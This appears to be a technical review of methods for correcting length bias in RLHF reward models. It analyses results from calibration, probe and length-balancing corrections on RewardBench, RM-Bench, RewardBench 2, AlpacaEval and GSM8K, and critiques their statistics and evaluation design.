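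In tests on other datasets and base models, the adaptive method always beat both uniform corrections but did not always beat the uncorrected reward model. On RM-static, which contains Anthropic's dialogues, its accuracy was 65.1 percent, compared with 63.4 percent without a correction. On Stack's technical questions, it was 59.1 percent, compared with 60.7 percent. It was 1.2 points below the uncorrected model with Llama-3-8B as the base model and 0.3 points below with Vicuna-13B. The correlations also changed with the dataset. Length balancing gave −0.11 on WebGPT but 0.32 on RM-static.

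Bu and colleagues tested whether the weight responds to the type of question, using answers from four Reddit forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened each chosen answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and used the absolute difference in accuracy between the two versions to measure how much length mattered. Across the forums, this measure tracked the correlation between human ratings and length more closely for the adaptive model than for ODIN. Because the measure is an absolute value, it would be just as high for a reward model that penalized length as for one that favored it equally strongly.

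They also trained policies with PPO against each reward model. The policy trained on the uncorrected reward wrote answers 32 percent longer than the starting model's. Relative to the same starting model, answers were 37 percent shorter with length balancing, 4 percent longer with ODIN and 15 percent longer with the adaptive method. GPT-4o then compared each corrected policy with the uncorrected one. The adaptive policy won 37 percent of comparisons and lost 28 percent, the ODIN policy won 28 percent and lost 31 percent, and the length-balanced policy won 25 percent and lost 45 percent.

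These policies are the more direct evidence of overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues define overcorrection as training that lowers the true quality of the policy's answers without shifting the policy toward some other feature that should not count. They prove that no score computed on a fixed audit distribution can distinguish this outcome from a successful correction, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. Length balancing looks like overcorrection in Bu and colleagues' results, but the percentages for each half of the comparisons are all even numbers, which suggests only 50 comparisons per half. With 100 in total, the length-balanced policy's deficit of 20 points is about two and a half standard errors, and the adaptive policy's lead of 9 points is about one. GPT-4o may also have marked down the length-balanced answers simply for being short.

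### Holding correctness fixed

Math problems can be used to test for overcorrection without relying on unreliable judges, because a solution can become much longer and still be correct. For each problem in their GSM8K test, Fein and colleagues assembled three solutions: a concise correct one (averaging 171 words), an incorrect one (184 words), and a verbose correct one (477 words). They then measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one.

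Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference to the reward when correctness is fixed, so that wordiness alone never causes a wrong solution to win. They do not require rewards to be independent of length everywhere. If a reward model meets their target, the two accuracies are equal. The table shows both accuracies before and after they used their probe to remove the length direction from the reward model's internal state.

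| Reward model | Concise correct, before (%) | Verbose correct, before (%) | Concise correct, after (%) | Verbose correct, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

The older DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they had similar lengths, but it picked the correct solution 83.7 percent of the time once that solution was padded. A benchmark whose correct answers happened to be longer would therefore overstate the model's ability to evaluate mathematics.

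The four newer reward models had the opposite problem. Padding the correct solution lowered their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points. The AllenAI model was affected most. It ranked an incorrect solution above the concise correct one on 18.8 percent of problems and above the verbose correct one on 43.8 percent. All four still ranked the correct solution higher more often than not, but on many problems the penalty for length reversed the ranking. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to remove a preference for wordiness from the training data. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a reward model with and without such curation.

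The probe reduced the gap between accuracy with concise solutions and accuracy with verbose ones for all five reward models. The gap fell from 34.2 points to 0.8 for DeBERTa and from 25 to 6.4 for the AllenAI model. For Skywork-Llama-8B it fell only from 7.5 to 5.5, and the change in accuracy with verbose solutions was not statistically significant. Accuracy with concise solutions did not change significantly for any of the models.

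A smaller gap does not by itself show that a reward model is accurate. After correction, wordiness barely affects the DeBERTa model, but the model is right less than half the time on both the concise and verbose versions, which is no better than chance. The corrected AllenAI model improved more usefully, recognizing verbose correct solutions 19 points more often and doing no worse on concise ones, although the gap alone would suggest that DeBERTa benefited most.

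This test still uses data much like the fitting data, which were also plain and padded GSM8K solutions. Fein and colleagues tested the probe's transfer to RewardBench 2 separately.

### What the triplets leave open

A reward model can have an accuracy gap of zero and still have a length bias. Suppose it gives a concise correct solution 5 points, a verbose correct one 4 and an incorrect one 1. Both correct solutions score higher than the incorrect one, so there is no gap, even though the verbose one scores a point lower than the concise one. Many people would approve of that penalty, since a school problem seldom needs a 477-word solution. But two reward models with the same penalty can have different gaps if one of them scores correct solutions above incorrect ones by a smaller margin.

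The triplets also lack a verbose incorrect solution, which makes it hard to tell whether a reward model penalizes length or evaluates long solutions poorly. A model that evaluates long solutions poorly may give them middling scores whether they are right or wrong, so correct ones would lose more often to short incorrect ones. Comparing verbose correct solutions with verbose incorrect ones would help, because a length penalty would lower both scores by similar amounts, while poor evaluation of long solutions would still reduce accuracy.

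Padding also changes more than the number of words. Fein and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make the solution at least two to three times longer by adding explanation, spelling out each step and including more context, while keeping the same final answer. The result may sound more like a textbook, repeat itself or contain a mistake in an added step, and any of these could explain a lower reward. The concise and incorrect solutions were not rewritten, so traces of rewriting could also affect the reward.

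Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how much a reward can shift when a rewrite changes more than the intended attribute. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and in one example the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would attribute this 2-point rise to the first letter. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the reward stayed at −5.6. Their method therefore compares the two rewrites, so that changes common to both cancel.

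This method gave much smaller length effects for several leading reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. One of the models was a version of FsfairX that its developers had retrained to reduce length bias, among other faults. Reber and colleagues found that it had improved less than the simple comparison suggested, and that the retraining may have introduced a penalty for complexity. If so, a test of length alone would have missed the overcorrection.

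The same approach could improve the GSM8K test. A language model would condense each padded solution, and the condensed version would replace the original concise one. But the side effects cancel only if they are the same for padding and condensing, and if their effect on the reward adds to that of length without interacting with it. The first condition may not hold here, because padding can introduce errors and condensing can remove useful steps.

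It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond mathematics. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing, where extra words often change what an answer says. The direction of the bias may also differ there. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested on everyday questions, including four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, still favored the wordier answer more often than not.

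## Preference benchmarks and their own length skew

Most researchers use a fixed benchmark to test whether a corrected score is a better guide to quality. Each prompt in the benchmark has stored answers and a label marking the better one. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model gives that answer the highest score. If the better answers are usually the shorter ones, a correction can raise accuracy simply by lowering the scores of long answers, so a rise in accuracy alone does not show that the corrected score is a better guide to quality.

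### Why the shorter answer often wins on RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 2,985 prompts with a chosen and a rejected answer. The prompts fall into four sections: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). When Huang and colleagues tested their calibration, they averaged the accuracies of the four sections, so Chat Hard makes up a quarter of the score even though it has only 15 percent of the pairs.

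Huang and colleagues report that always choosing the shorter answer is correct about 60 percent of the time on RewardBench and about 90 percent of the time on Chat Hard. The best of the 20 leading reward models that Lambert and colleagues listed in 2024 scored 76.8 percent on Chat Hard, about 13 points lower than always choosing the shorter answer.

The way Chat Hard was built probably explains this. Of its 456 pairs, 319 come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a dataset designed to fool language models that act as judges. Many of the rejected answers look polished but respond to a slightly different prompt, and polished answers are often long. In the Safety section, the chosen answer is a refusal in 490 of 740 pairs, and refusals tend to be short. The other 250 pairs have the opposite skew, because the chosen answer helps with a harmless request that only sounds dangerous.

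RewardBench's skew toward shorter answers is small outside the Chat Hard section. If the overall figure of 60 percent counts every pair equally, the shorter answer is right in about 55 percent of the pairs outside Chat Hard. If it is an average of the four sections, the other three average 50 percent. So interpreting a correction's gain on RewardBench requires a breakdown by section.

### What the skew does to the calibration gain

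Huang and colleagues obtained their largest average gain, 3.11 points across 33 reward models, by subtracting the fixed penalty of 0.001 per character and then calibrating the result. Calibration alone gained 2.93 points. The calibration was fitted without the labels, so it was not guaranteed to improve accuracy.

The improvement could still be a product of the length skew. A rise of 12.4 points on Chat Hard would lift the four-section average by 3.11 with no change elsewhere, and it requires judging only 57 more pairs correctly. Across reward models, the correlation between a model's preference for length and its improvement was 0.76 on Chat Hard and 0.47 on the whole benchmark. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that calibration helps the most biased models most. But a reward model that favors long answers is bound to score badly on pairs where the shorter answer is correct nine times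 in ten, so reducing that preference would raise its score there whether or not it judged quality better on other data.

The best calibration strength is further evidence that the skew matters. Average accuracy peaked at γ = 1.4, past the point of zero correlation between score and length, where the scores favor short answers. Huang and colleagues explain that the ideal correlation on this benchmark is slightly negative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60 percent chance that the shorter answer is better corresponds to a lead of 0.41 points, and a 90 percent chance to a lead of 2.2. Adding such a lead to the scores of shorter answers would improve predictions on RewardBench but introduce a bias on any benchmark without the skew. If longer answers had won 60 percent of the pairs, the best strength would probably have been below 1, so the benchmark cannot show how strong a correction should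 be in general.

Some of the gain is less likely to come from the benchmark's length skew. At γ = 1 the corrected scores are almost uncorrelated with length, so the reward models are not just picking the shorter answer. When Shinoda and colleagues reran calibration for the reward model FsfairX, accuracy rose by 8.0 points on pairs whose better answer was shorter and fell by 1.7 on pairs whose better answer was longer. Weighting the two kinds of pairs equally to remove the skew would give a gain of 3.2 points, close to the 3.4 they measured on the benchmark as it is. If the better answer were shorter in only 40 percent of pairs, the gain would still be 2.2 points.

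The proportion of short winners therefore explains little of the gain for this reward model. The kind of pair may matter more. The reweighting assumes that calibration would help just as much on other pairs with a short winner, but many of those in RewardBench are adversarial. Shinoda and colleagues found no gain for FsfairX on RM-Bench.

### Ranking 184 language models

Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank 184 language models on AlpacaEval, a test that does not use RewardBench's labels. For each prompt, they converted the difference between a language model's reward and the GPT-4 baseline's into a Bradley–Terry probability of winning. They then ranked the language models by win rate, the average of these probabilities over all prompts. They had chosen the eight reward models from ten leading ones because their length bias was strong, so the test favors corrections.

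After calibration, agreement with human votes generally improved. The ranking from one reward model, GRM-llama3-8B-distill, had a Spearman correlation of 0.975 with Chatbot Arena's February ranking. The ranking from another, FsfairX, had a correlation of 0.951 with the August ranking, which covers more models. Calibration did about as well as the regression behind the length-controlled win rate, but that regression also requires knowing which model wrote each answer and which instruction the answer responds to.

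This is better evidence of quality than a falling correlation with length, because the human votes weren't used to fit the curve. But it concerns averages over hundreds of prompts, for 184 models that differ greatly in ability. A reward model can put those models in nearly the right order and still choose the longest of several similar answers to a single prompt. The calibrated rankings also usually agreed better with a length-adjusted version of the Arena ranking, but this supports the correction only if that adjustment removed bias rather than real differences in quality.

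The corrections differed more in how much a language model's win rate changed when a prompt asked it to be brief or detailed. The table gives the normalized variance that Huang and colleagues measured for three of the eight reward models.

| Reward model | Fixed penalty (%) | Length-controlled regression (%) | Calibration (%) | Penalty, then calibration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| internlm2-7b-reward | 13.6 | 10.6 | 9.0 | 25.6 |
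| FsfairX | 20.2 | 12.7 | 10.1 | 19.0 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 37.8 | 18.3 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

The combination that did best on RewardBench does worse here than calibration alone for seven of the eight reward models and ties with it for the eighth. Huang and colleagues again point to the larger length gaps in AlpacaEval, but the result is still puzzling because calibration fits short straight lines, which should absorb any straight-line penalty subtracted beforehand. The two versions should therefore give the same scores on any dataset. Choosing a correction by its RewardBench score would have meant choosing the version that was easier to manipulate on AlpacaEval.

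Low sensitivity to requests for detail is not always good. Such a request can make an answer more useful, in which case the win rate should rise. A reward model that gave random scores would also show low sensitivity.

### Correctness against style in RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates correctness from style by presenting each right and wrong answer in three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, so a reward model cannot do well by recognizing the style of a stronger language model. For the chat prompts, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into correct answers. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several solutions and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

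Three right and three wrong versions make nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues sort them into three groups and report an accuracy for each:

- Easy: the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100 percent on the easy comparisons and zero on the hard ones. Each prompt has three of each, so a general preference for long or short answers does not raise the overall score. This balance removes most of the skew that makes RewardBench results hard to interpret.

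The leading reward model in the 2024 tests, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0 percent on easy comparisons, 74.7 on normal ones and 46.6 on hard ones, where the wrong answer was more elaborate. It therefore preferred the wrong answer in more than half of the hard comparisons. The chat model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5 percent on easy comparisons and 69.4 on hard ones, so it apparently favored plainer answers. Its hard accuracy was the highest among the top 20, but its average was more than 5 points below Skywork's. A developer who looked only at hard accuracy could mistake a bias toward short answers for a successful correction.

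The three accuracies also give a rough idea of how much a good correction could raise the average. If a correction removed the influence of style and changed nothing else, easy and hard accuracy would both move to about the normal level. FsfairX scored 86.5 percent on easy comparisons, 71.3 on normal and 43.3 on hard, an average of 67.0, so it could gain about 4 points. Calibration did not raise its average, which suggests either that the scores hardly changed or that losses on easy comparisons cancelled gains on hard ones, but the average alone is not enough to tell which.

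The most elaborate answers in RM-Bench add formatting as well as words, so comparing concise and detailed plain text isolates length better. The length gap in that comparison varies greatly by domain, and a length bias that decides most of the chat comparisons may hardly affect the code ones. In chat, concise right answers average 40 tokens and detailed wrong answers average 406, while in code the averages are 503 and 623.

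Within a style, right and wrong answers have similar lengths, although detailed wrong answers in chat are about 16 percent longer than detailed right ones. Correctness should therefore explain little of a reward model's preference for longer answers to the same prompt. A within-prompt correlation between length and reward would be a fairly direct measure of length bias here, unlike the pooled correlation that Li and colleagues reported for DIR.

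### What RewardBench 2 changes

RewardBench had other weaknesses as a test of the newest reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when used in training. RewardBench's prompts also came from tests that developers already used to evaluate language models. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70 percent of the prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and checked for overlap with 20 common evaluations. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

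Part of that drop comes from having three wrong answers to each prompt instead of one, which also makes the benchmark more sensitive to length bias. If length is unrelated to correctness, a single wrong answer is longer than the right one half the time, but at least one of three wrong answers is longer three-quarters of the time. A bonus for length is therefore more likely to put a wrong answer first, and a penalty for length is more likely to put a short wrong answer first.

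Malik and colleagues' method of verifying correctness varied by domain, but they did not match right and wrong answers by length. For the precise-instruction prompts, one language model wrote all four answers, which should keep their style and length similar. The safety prompts have one refusal and three answers that comply, so the right answer is probably the shortest in many cases. The wrong answers in the Focus domain are responses to altered prompts, a method borrowed from LLMBar. Researchers who test a length correction on RewardBench 2 should therefore report, for each domain, the accuracy of always choosing the shortest answer and of always choosing the longest.

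### A probe from school mathematics tested on RewardBench 2

Fein and colleagues fitted their probe to plain and padded GSM8K solutions, all of them school mathematics and all written by one language model. They then applied it unchanged to RewardBench 2, which has varied prompts and answers from many models. Of the tests described so far, this one moves a correction furthest from its fitting data. The table gives the pooled Spearman correlation between reward and length, and the accuracy, before and after the correction.

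| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.067 | 26.4 | 24.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | 0.441 | 79.8 | 77.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.305 | 89.4 | 89.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.305 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.496 | 69.8 | 69.0 |

For DeBERTa, the probe transferred well as a correction for length. A direction found in padded arithmetic solutions accounted for nearly all of the pooled correlation between score and length on much more varied answers. But the reward model's accuracy was close to the 25 percent expected from guessing both before and after the correction, so its score was still not a useful guide to quality.

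For the other four reward models, the correlation rose. Fein and colleagues interpret this to mean that the probe repaired an overcorrection. These models had penalized padded solutions on GSM8K, so removing the length direction should raise the scores of long answers, and the researchers report that it did. The AllenAI model had the largest penalty on GSM8K and also the largest rise in correlation, which fits their account. The probe can correct a penalty on length as well as a preference for it, so a rise does not mean that it malfunctioned.

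However, longer answers already scored higher on RewardBench 2 before the correction. If the aim was to make scores depend less on length, the probe moved all four models in the wrong direction. The repair account can still be right if the positive correlation came from better content or differences between prompts and masked a penalty on length itself. Comparing equally good answers of different lengths to the same prompt could settle this, but a pooled correlation cannot.

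The rewards offer some evidence against a repair. For the AllenAI model, the average reward of right answers fell from 0.41 to 0.34, while that of wrong answers rose from −2.40 to −2.15, so the gap shrank from 2.81 to 2.49 points. Fein and colleagues see such narrowing as a sign that the probe removed spurious influences on the reward. But most of the change here came from higher scores for wrong answers, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points, so it is hard to call this an improvement.

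That fall may be noise, because the significance level Fein and colleagues report for this model implies a standard error of roughly 1.0 to 1.3 points, which puts the loss between one and two standard errors. The probe still affected length-related scores outside mathematics, but there is no evidence that it improved the AllenAI model's ranking, and it barely changed the accuracy of the two larger Skywork models.

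For Skywork-Llama-8B after correction, Fein and colleagues report a correlation of 0.305 with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.256 to 0.298, which does not include 0.305, so at least one of these figures is wrong. If the interval is right, the estimate is probably near its midpoint of 0.277, only 0.01 above the uncorrected value. If 0.305 is right, an interval of the usual width would run from about 0.285 to 0.325 and barely overlap the uncorrected interval, which ends at 0.289.

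Fein and colleagues conclude from the overlap of the printed intervals that this model's correlation did not change significantly. Overlap is a weak test even with correct numbers, because both correlations come from the same answers. A better test would resample the prompts, compute both correlations each time and examine the difference. The AllenAI result does not depend on this error, since its intervals, 0.350–0.389 and 0.423–0.460, do not overlap.

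### Whether a 5-point margin is too wide

Average accuracy over the five reward models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Fein and colleagues tested whether the loss was smaller than 5 points and found that it was, both on average and for each model. They chose 5 points because it is about the spread among the top five entries on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. A correction could therefore move the best reward model from first place to about fifth and still count as harmless. Five points is also more than the 3.11-point gain that Huang and colleagues present as a substantial improvement.

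The test is almost meaningless for DeBERTa, because replacing its scores with random numbers would give about 25 percent, a loss of only 1.4 points. For the AllenAI model, the standard error implied by the test allows for a loss of about 4 points, and an observed loss of 1.9 points leaves almost no chance of passing a test with a 2-point margin.

An overall margin can also hide a large loss in one domain. The official RewardBench 2 score, which weights all six domains equally, is 84.1 percent for Skywork-Llama-8B. Weighting the domains by their number of prompts gives about 89 percent, close to the 89.4 that Fein and colleagues report, so they probably counted each prompt equally. Mathematics, with 183 prompts, would then make up about a tenth of the total, and a 20-point drop in its accuracy would lower the overall score by only about 2 points.

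## Best-of-64 selection on held-out prompts: two corrections compared

A developer who uses best-of-N needs a reward model that picks well among one policy's answers to the same prompt, and benchmark accuracy does not measure this directly. Fein and colleagues tested their own probe and the calibration by Huang and colleagues in this setting. Lamparth and colleagues, who argue that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction worked, reanalyzed the results. Calibration almost removed the pooled correlation between reward and length, but it made most of the reward models depend more on length when choosing among answers to one prompt. The probe reduced that dependence, but there is little evidence that it led to better answers, except with the weakest reward model.

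### Design

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to every prompt. Fein and colleagues fitted both corrections on 293 AlpacaEval prompts and tested them on the other 512. For GSM8K, they fitted the corrections on 512 questions and tested them on another 807. They fitted a separate curve and probe for each of the five reward models on each dataset.

For calibration, they pooled all the answers to the fitting prompts and fitted a LOWESS curve of reward against length. They fitted each local line to the nearest third of the data and reduced the weight of outlying answers over three rounds. They subtracted the whole curve (γ = 1) and used the same settings for every reward model. Huang and colleagues had always fitted the curve to the same answers they corrected, so this experiment also tests a stored curve on new prompts.

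The AlpacaEval probe contrasts 586 long answers with 586 short ones, two of each from every fitting prompt.

Each reward model then picked its highest-scoring answer to every test prompt, with and without the correction. On GSM8K, Fein and colleagues measure quality as the share of picks that are correct. On AlpacaEval, a language-model judge compared the corrected pick with the uncorrected one, and they report the length-controlled win rate, where 50 percent means the correction made no difference on balance.

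### Results on AlpacaEval

The table gives the average within-prompt correlation between reward and length on the 512 test prompts. The last row averages the absolute values of these correlations.

| Reward model | Correlation, no correction | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, probe | Win rate, calibration (%) | Win rate, probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
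| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| Average | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 | 49.7 | 51.1 |

Calibration worked by the measure it was designed for, reducing the mean absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 on prompts not used in the fit. This shows that a stored curve can carry over to new prompts from the same collection, at least when the same model writes the answers, so the result is more than the success by construction that Lamparth and colleagues call it.

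Within prompts, the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and all three Skywork models switched from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones. The change was largest for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, whose selected answer went from about 0.2 standard deviations longer than the average candidate to about 0.5 shorter, assuming rewards and lengths are roughly normally distributed. A developer who looked only at the pooled correlation would have thought the length bias was gone.

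The probe brought the correlation closer to zero for every reward model and never reversed its sign. It was least effective for Skywork-Llama-8B, where about two-thirds of the correlation remained. For that model, calibration brought the correlation closer to zero than the probe did.

Fein and colleagues separately measured how much information about length remains after removing a single direction. They trained a linear classifier to tell long answers from short ones using the model's internal state, removed the direction it had found, and trained another. Their score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random long answer above a random short one, so 0.5 is guessing. The score fell from 0.999 to 0.587 for Skywork-Llama-8B and from 1.000 to 0.770 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The smaller model had more length information left, yet on AlpacaEval the probe removed a larger share of its correlation.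 The classifier test used the plain and padded math solutions, so it may be weak evidence of how these models represent length in answers to open-ended instructions.

### Results on GSM8K

| Reward model | Correlation, no correction | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, probe | Accuracy, no correction (%) | Accuracy, calibration (%) | Accuracy, probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 36.4 |
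| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 71.5 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 65.7 |
| Average | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 | 62.1 | 61.2 | 62.8 |

Calibration raised the average within-question correlation between reward and length only from 0.076 to 0.096, but it had opposite effects on DeBERTa and the other four reward models. It removed nearly all of DeBERTa's strong bias toward longer solutions. The other four had almost no length dependence before calibration. Calibration introduced a bias toward longer solutions in this group, raising its average correlation from 0.020 to 0.117.

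The probe left all five correlations within 0.013 of zero. Fein and colleagues write that it moved them all toward zero, but the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B moved slightly away, from −0.005 to −0.008, though both values are too small to matter.

Calibration made the newer models' within-prompt correlations more negative on AlpacaEval and more positive on GSM8K, so the curves it subtracted must have risen with length on balance on AlpacaEval and fallen on GSM8K. The GSM8K curves probably fell because harder problems take longer solutions and a small model gets them wrong more often. Long solutions would then earn low rewards on average, even if length had no effect on the choice among solutions to the same problem, and subtracting the falling curve would give long solutions an advantage they didn't have before.

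### Did the selected answers improve?

GSM8K gives the cleaner evidence because a correct solution is correct whatever its length. With the probe, average accuracy rose by 0.7 points, but all of that came from DeBERTa, which got about 29 more of the 807 questions right. For each of the other four reward models, the total changed by at most two questions. Even then, DeBERTa's accuracy was about 30 points below that of the next-worst model. Neither table includes the accuracy of an answer drawn at random from the 64, so it is also unclear whether selecting answers with DeBERTa is better than choosing at random.

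Calibration lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points, mostly because the AllenAI model got about 29 fewer questions right. Skywork-Qwen-8B lost only about five questions, even though calibration shifted its correlation with length slightly more. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B gained about three. The size of the shift in correlation is therefore a poor guide to how much a correction changes the quality of the picks. The tables give no margins of error for accuracy, so small differences like these could easily be noise.

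The AlpacaEval results lead to the same conclusion. Under calibration, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the strongest length dependence of the five models but had the highest win rate. The AllenAI model lost with both corrections. The probe brought its correlation with length almost to zero, and its win rate fell to 46.2 percent. Calibration moved the correlation further from zero, but the win rate fell only to 48.7 percent. The probe reduced the model's penalty on long answers and calibration increased it, so an original penalty that was too large, or too small, cannot explain both losses.

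The small model's longest answers may often ramble or repeat themselves, which could explain the probe's loss. The direction from short to long would then partly represent rambling, and removing it would take away a justified penalty. Fein and colleagues did not check the selected answers for this. Lamparth and colleagues count the AllenAI result as a failure of the probe, but they cannot say whether the reward model became worse or began to favor some other irrelevant feature, because the experiment tracked only length.

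The win rates are also less certain than the published significance levels suggest. Calibrated DeBERTa's win rate of 50.43 percent is reported as significantly above 50 at the 5 percent level, which requires a standard error of about 0.2 points. With 512 prompts, the standard error would be that small only if the judge's probability on a typical prompt were about 5 points from the average. If the judge gave all-or-nothing verdicts, the standard error would be about 2.2 points.

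The true value should be somewhat lower than 2.2, because a prompt adds no uncertainty when the corrected and uncorrected reward models pick the same answer. But it would be as low as 0.2 only if nearly all the picks were the same. More likely, the reported error reflects only how much the regression's predictions vary from prompt to prompt and leaves out the uncertainty in the regression's coefficients. With a standard error of 2.2 points, the probe's gain for DeBERTa would be about two standard errors from parity and its loss for the AllenAI model about 1.7. Every other result in the table would be within one standard error of parity.

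### Limits of the length-controlled win rate

Even a precise length-controlled win rate would be hard to interpret, because it adjusts for length with a single effect for all prompts. Fein and colleagues compare this weakness to the one they criticize in calibration. Their main measure of quality on AlpacaEval therefore relies on the same kind of global adjustment as the method it is used to evaluate.

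The adjustment is also incomplete. When Dubois and colleagues varied the requested level of detail, the length-controlled win rate of a June 2023 version of GPT-4 was 21.6 percent with concise answers and 33.8 percent with detailed ones. For Mixtral-8x7B it barely changed, from 23.0 to 23.2 percent. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar experiment with a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to follow length instructions. Its rate ranged from 23 to 29 percent when only the requested length changed. Some of these differences may reflect real differences in quality, since a request for brevity can make an answer less useful. But the GPT-4 and Llama differences are at least as large as any effect in the best-of-64 experiment, so a correction could gain or lose a few points just by changing the length of the answers it selects.

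Lamparth and colleagues recognize this problem for the two reward models that lost under calibration. They say they based their negative verdict as much on the within-prompt correlations as on the win rates. The correlations show that the scores became more dependent on length, but they are not evidence that the selected answers got worse.

The regression can also overrate bad answers that are short. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7 percent. Without a safeguard, the length-controlled rate was 25.9 percent, because the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that answers of normal length would do well. A penalty on the size of the length coefficient reduced the rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times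 the ordinary rate. No length correction would produce such extreme answers, but if one made a reward model pick answers too short to be useful, the same error could inflate their length-controlled win rate.

A related problem would arise if the corrected picks were shorter on almost every prompt, because the regression could not separate a judge's dislike of short answers from a real fall in quality. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) explains that the regression needs both long and short answers from every model to estimate the effect of length, and that AlpacaEval does not check whether it has them. The paper suggests prompting models for longer or shorter answers to supply the missing lengths.

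A simpler check would be to report the lengths of the responses picked from the 64 candidates with and without each correction, then compare win rates on prompts where the two picks have similar lengths. The lengths would also show how each correction affected selection. The published tables contain only correlations over all the candidates.

### Is the comparison fair to calibration?

The probe has an advantage because it was fitted to differences between answers to the same prompt, which is also what Fein and colleagues test, while the calibration curve was fitted to pooled answers. The probe also acts on the internal state, while the curve acts on the finished score. Because the two methods differ in both fitting and where they act, the experiment cannot show whether access to the internal state helps.

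A fairer baseline would be a straight line or curve fitted to the same answers after centering rewards and lengths by prompt. It might well perform about the same as the probe on new prompts from the same collection, and it would work with reward models whose internal states are not available.

Testing calibration within prompts is still reasonable, because Huang and colleagues used it that way to choose training pairs for DPO. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for policies based on Llama-3-8B and about 7 points for those based on gemma2-9b. The best-of-64 results do not contradict these gains, because Huang and colleagues used different reward models, took answers from stronger policies, and trained on the selected pairs with DPO instead of simply returning the best answer.

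Lamparth and colleagues also ran calibration at only one strength. They kept γ at 1 because that setting is meant to remove the pooled correlation, and because the original work had also used one setting across reward models. A weaker correction would have looked better for some models. If the within-prompt correlation changes in proportion to γ, it would reach zero on AlpacaEval at a γ of about 0.7 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.3 for the two Skywork-Qwen models. DeBERTa would need about 1.4. No positive value would work for the AllenAI model, because calibration moved its correlation in the wrong direction. Tuning γ could therefore have narrowed the gap between the methods, but a developer would need to measure the within-prompt correlation for each reward model to choose the value.

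The people who ran the comparison also devised the probe. Daniel Fein, Max Lamparth and Mykel Kochenderfer co-wrote both papers, which report the same figures, so the reanalysis is not an independent replication. Fein and colleagues emphasize that the win rate improved for four of the five reward models. In the reanalysis, Lamparth and colleagues interpret the probe's results more cautiously, pointing out that GSM8K accuracy hardly changed for three of those four.

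### New prompts from a familiar source

Fein and colleagues conclude that the probe transfers from the data it was built from to selecting answers. The evidence supports this for new prompts from the same source, answered by the same small model. They built a new probe for each source, so the experiment does not show whether a probe built from AlpacaEval answers would work on math problems, or the reverse.

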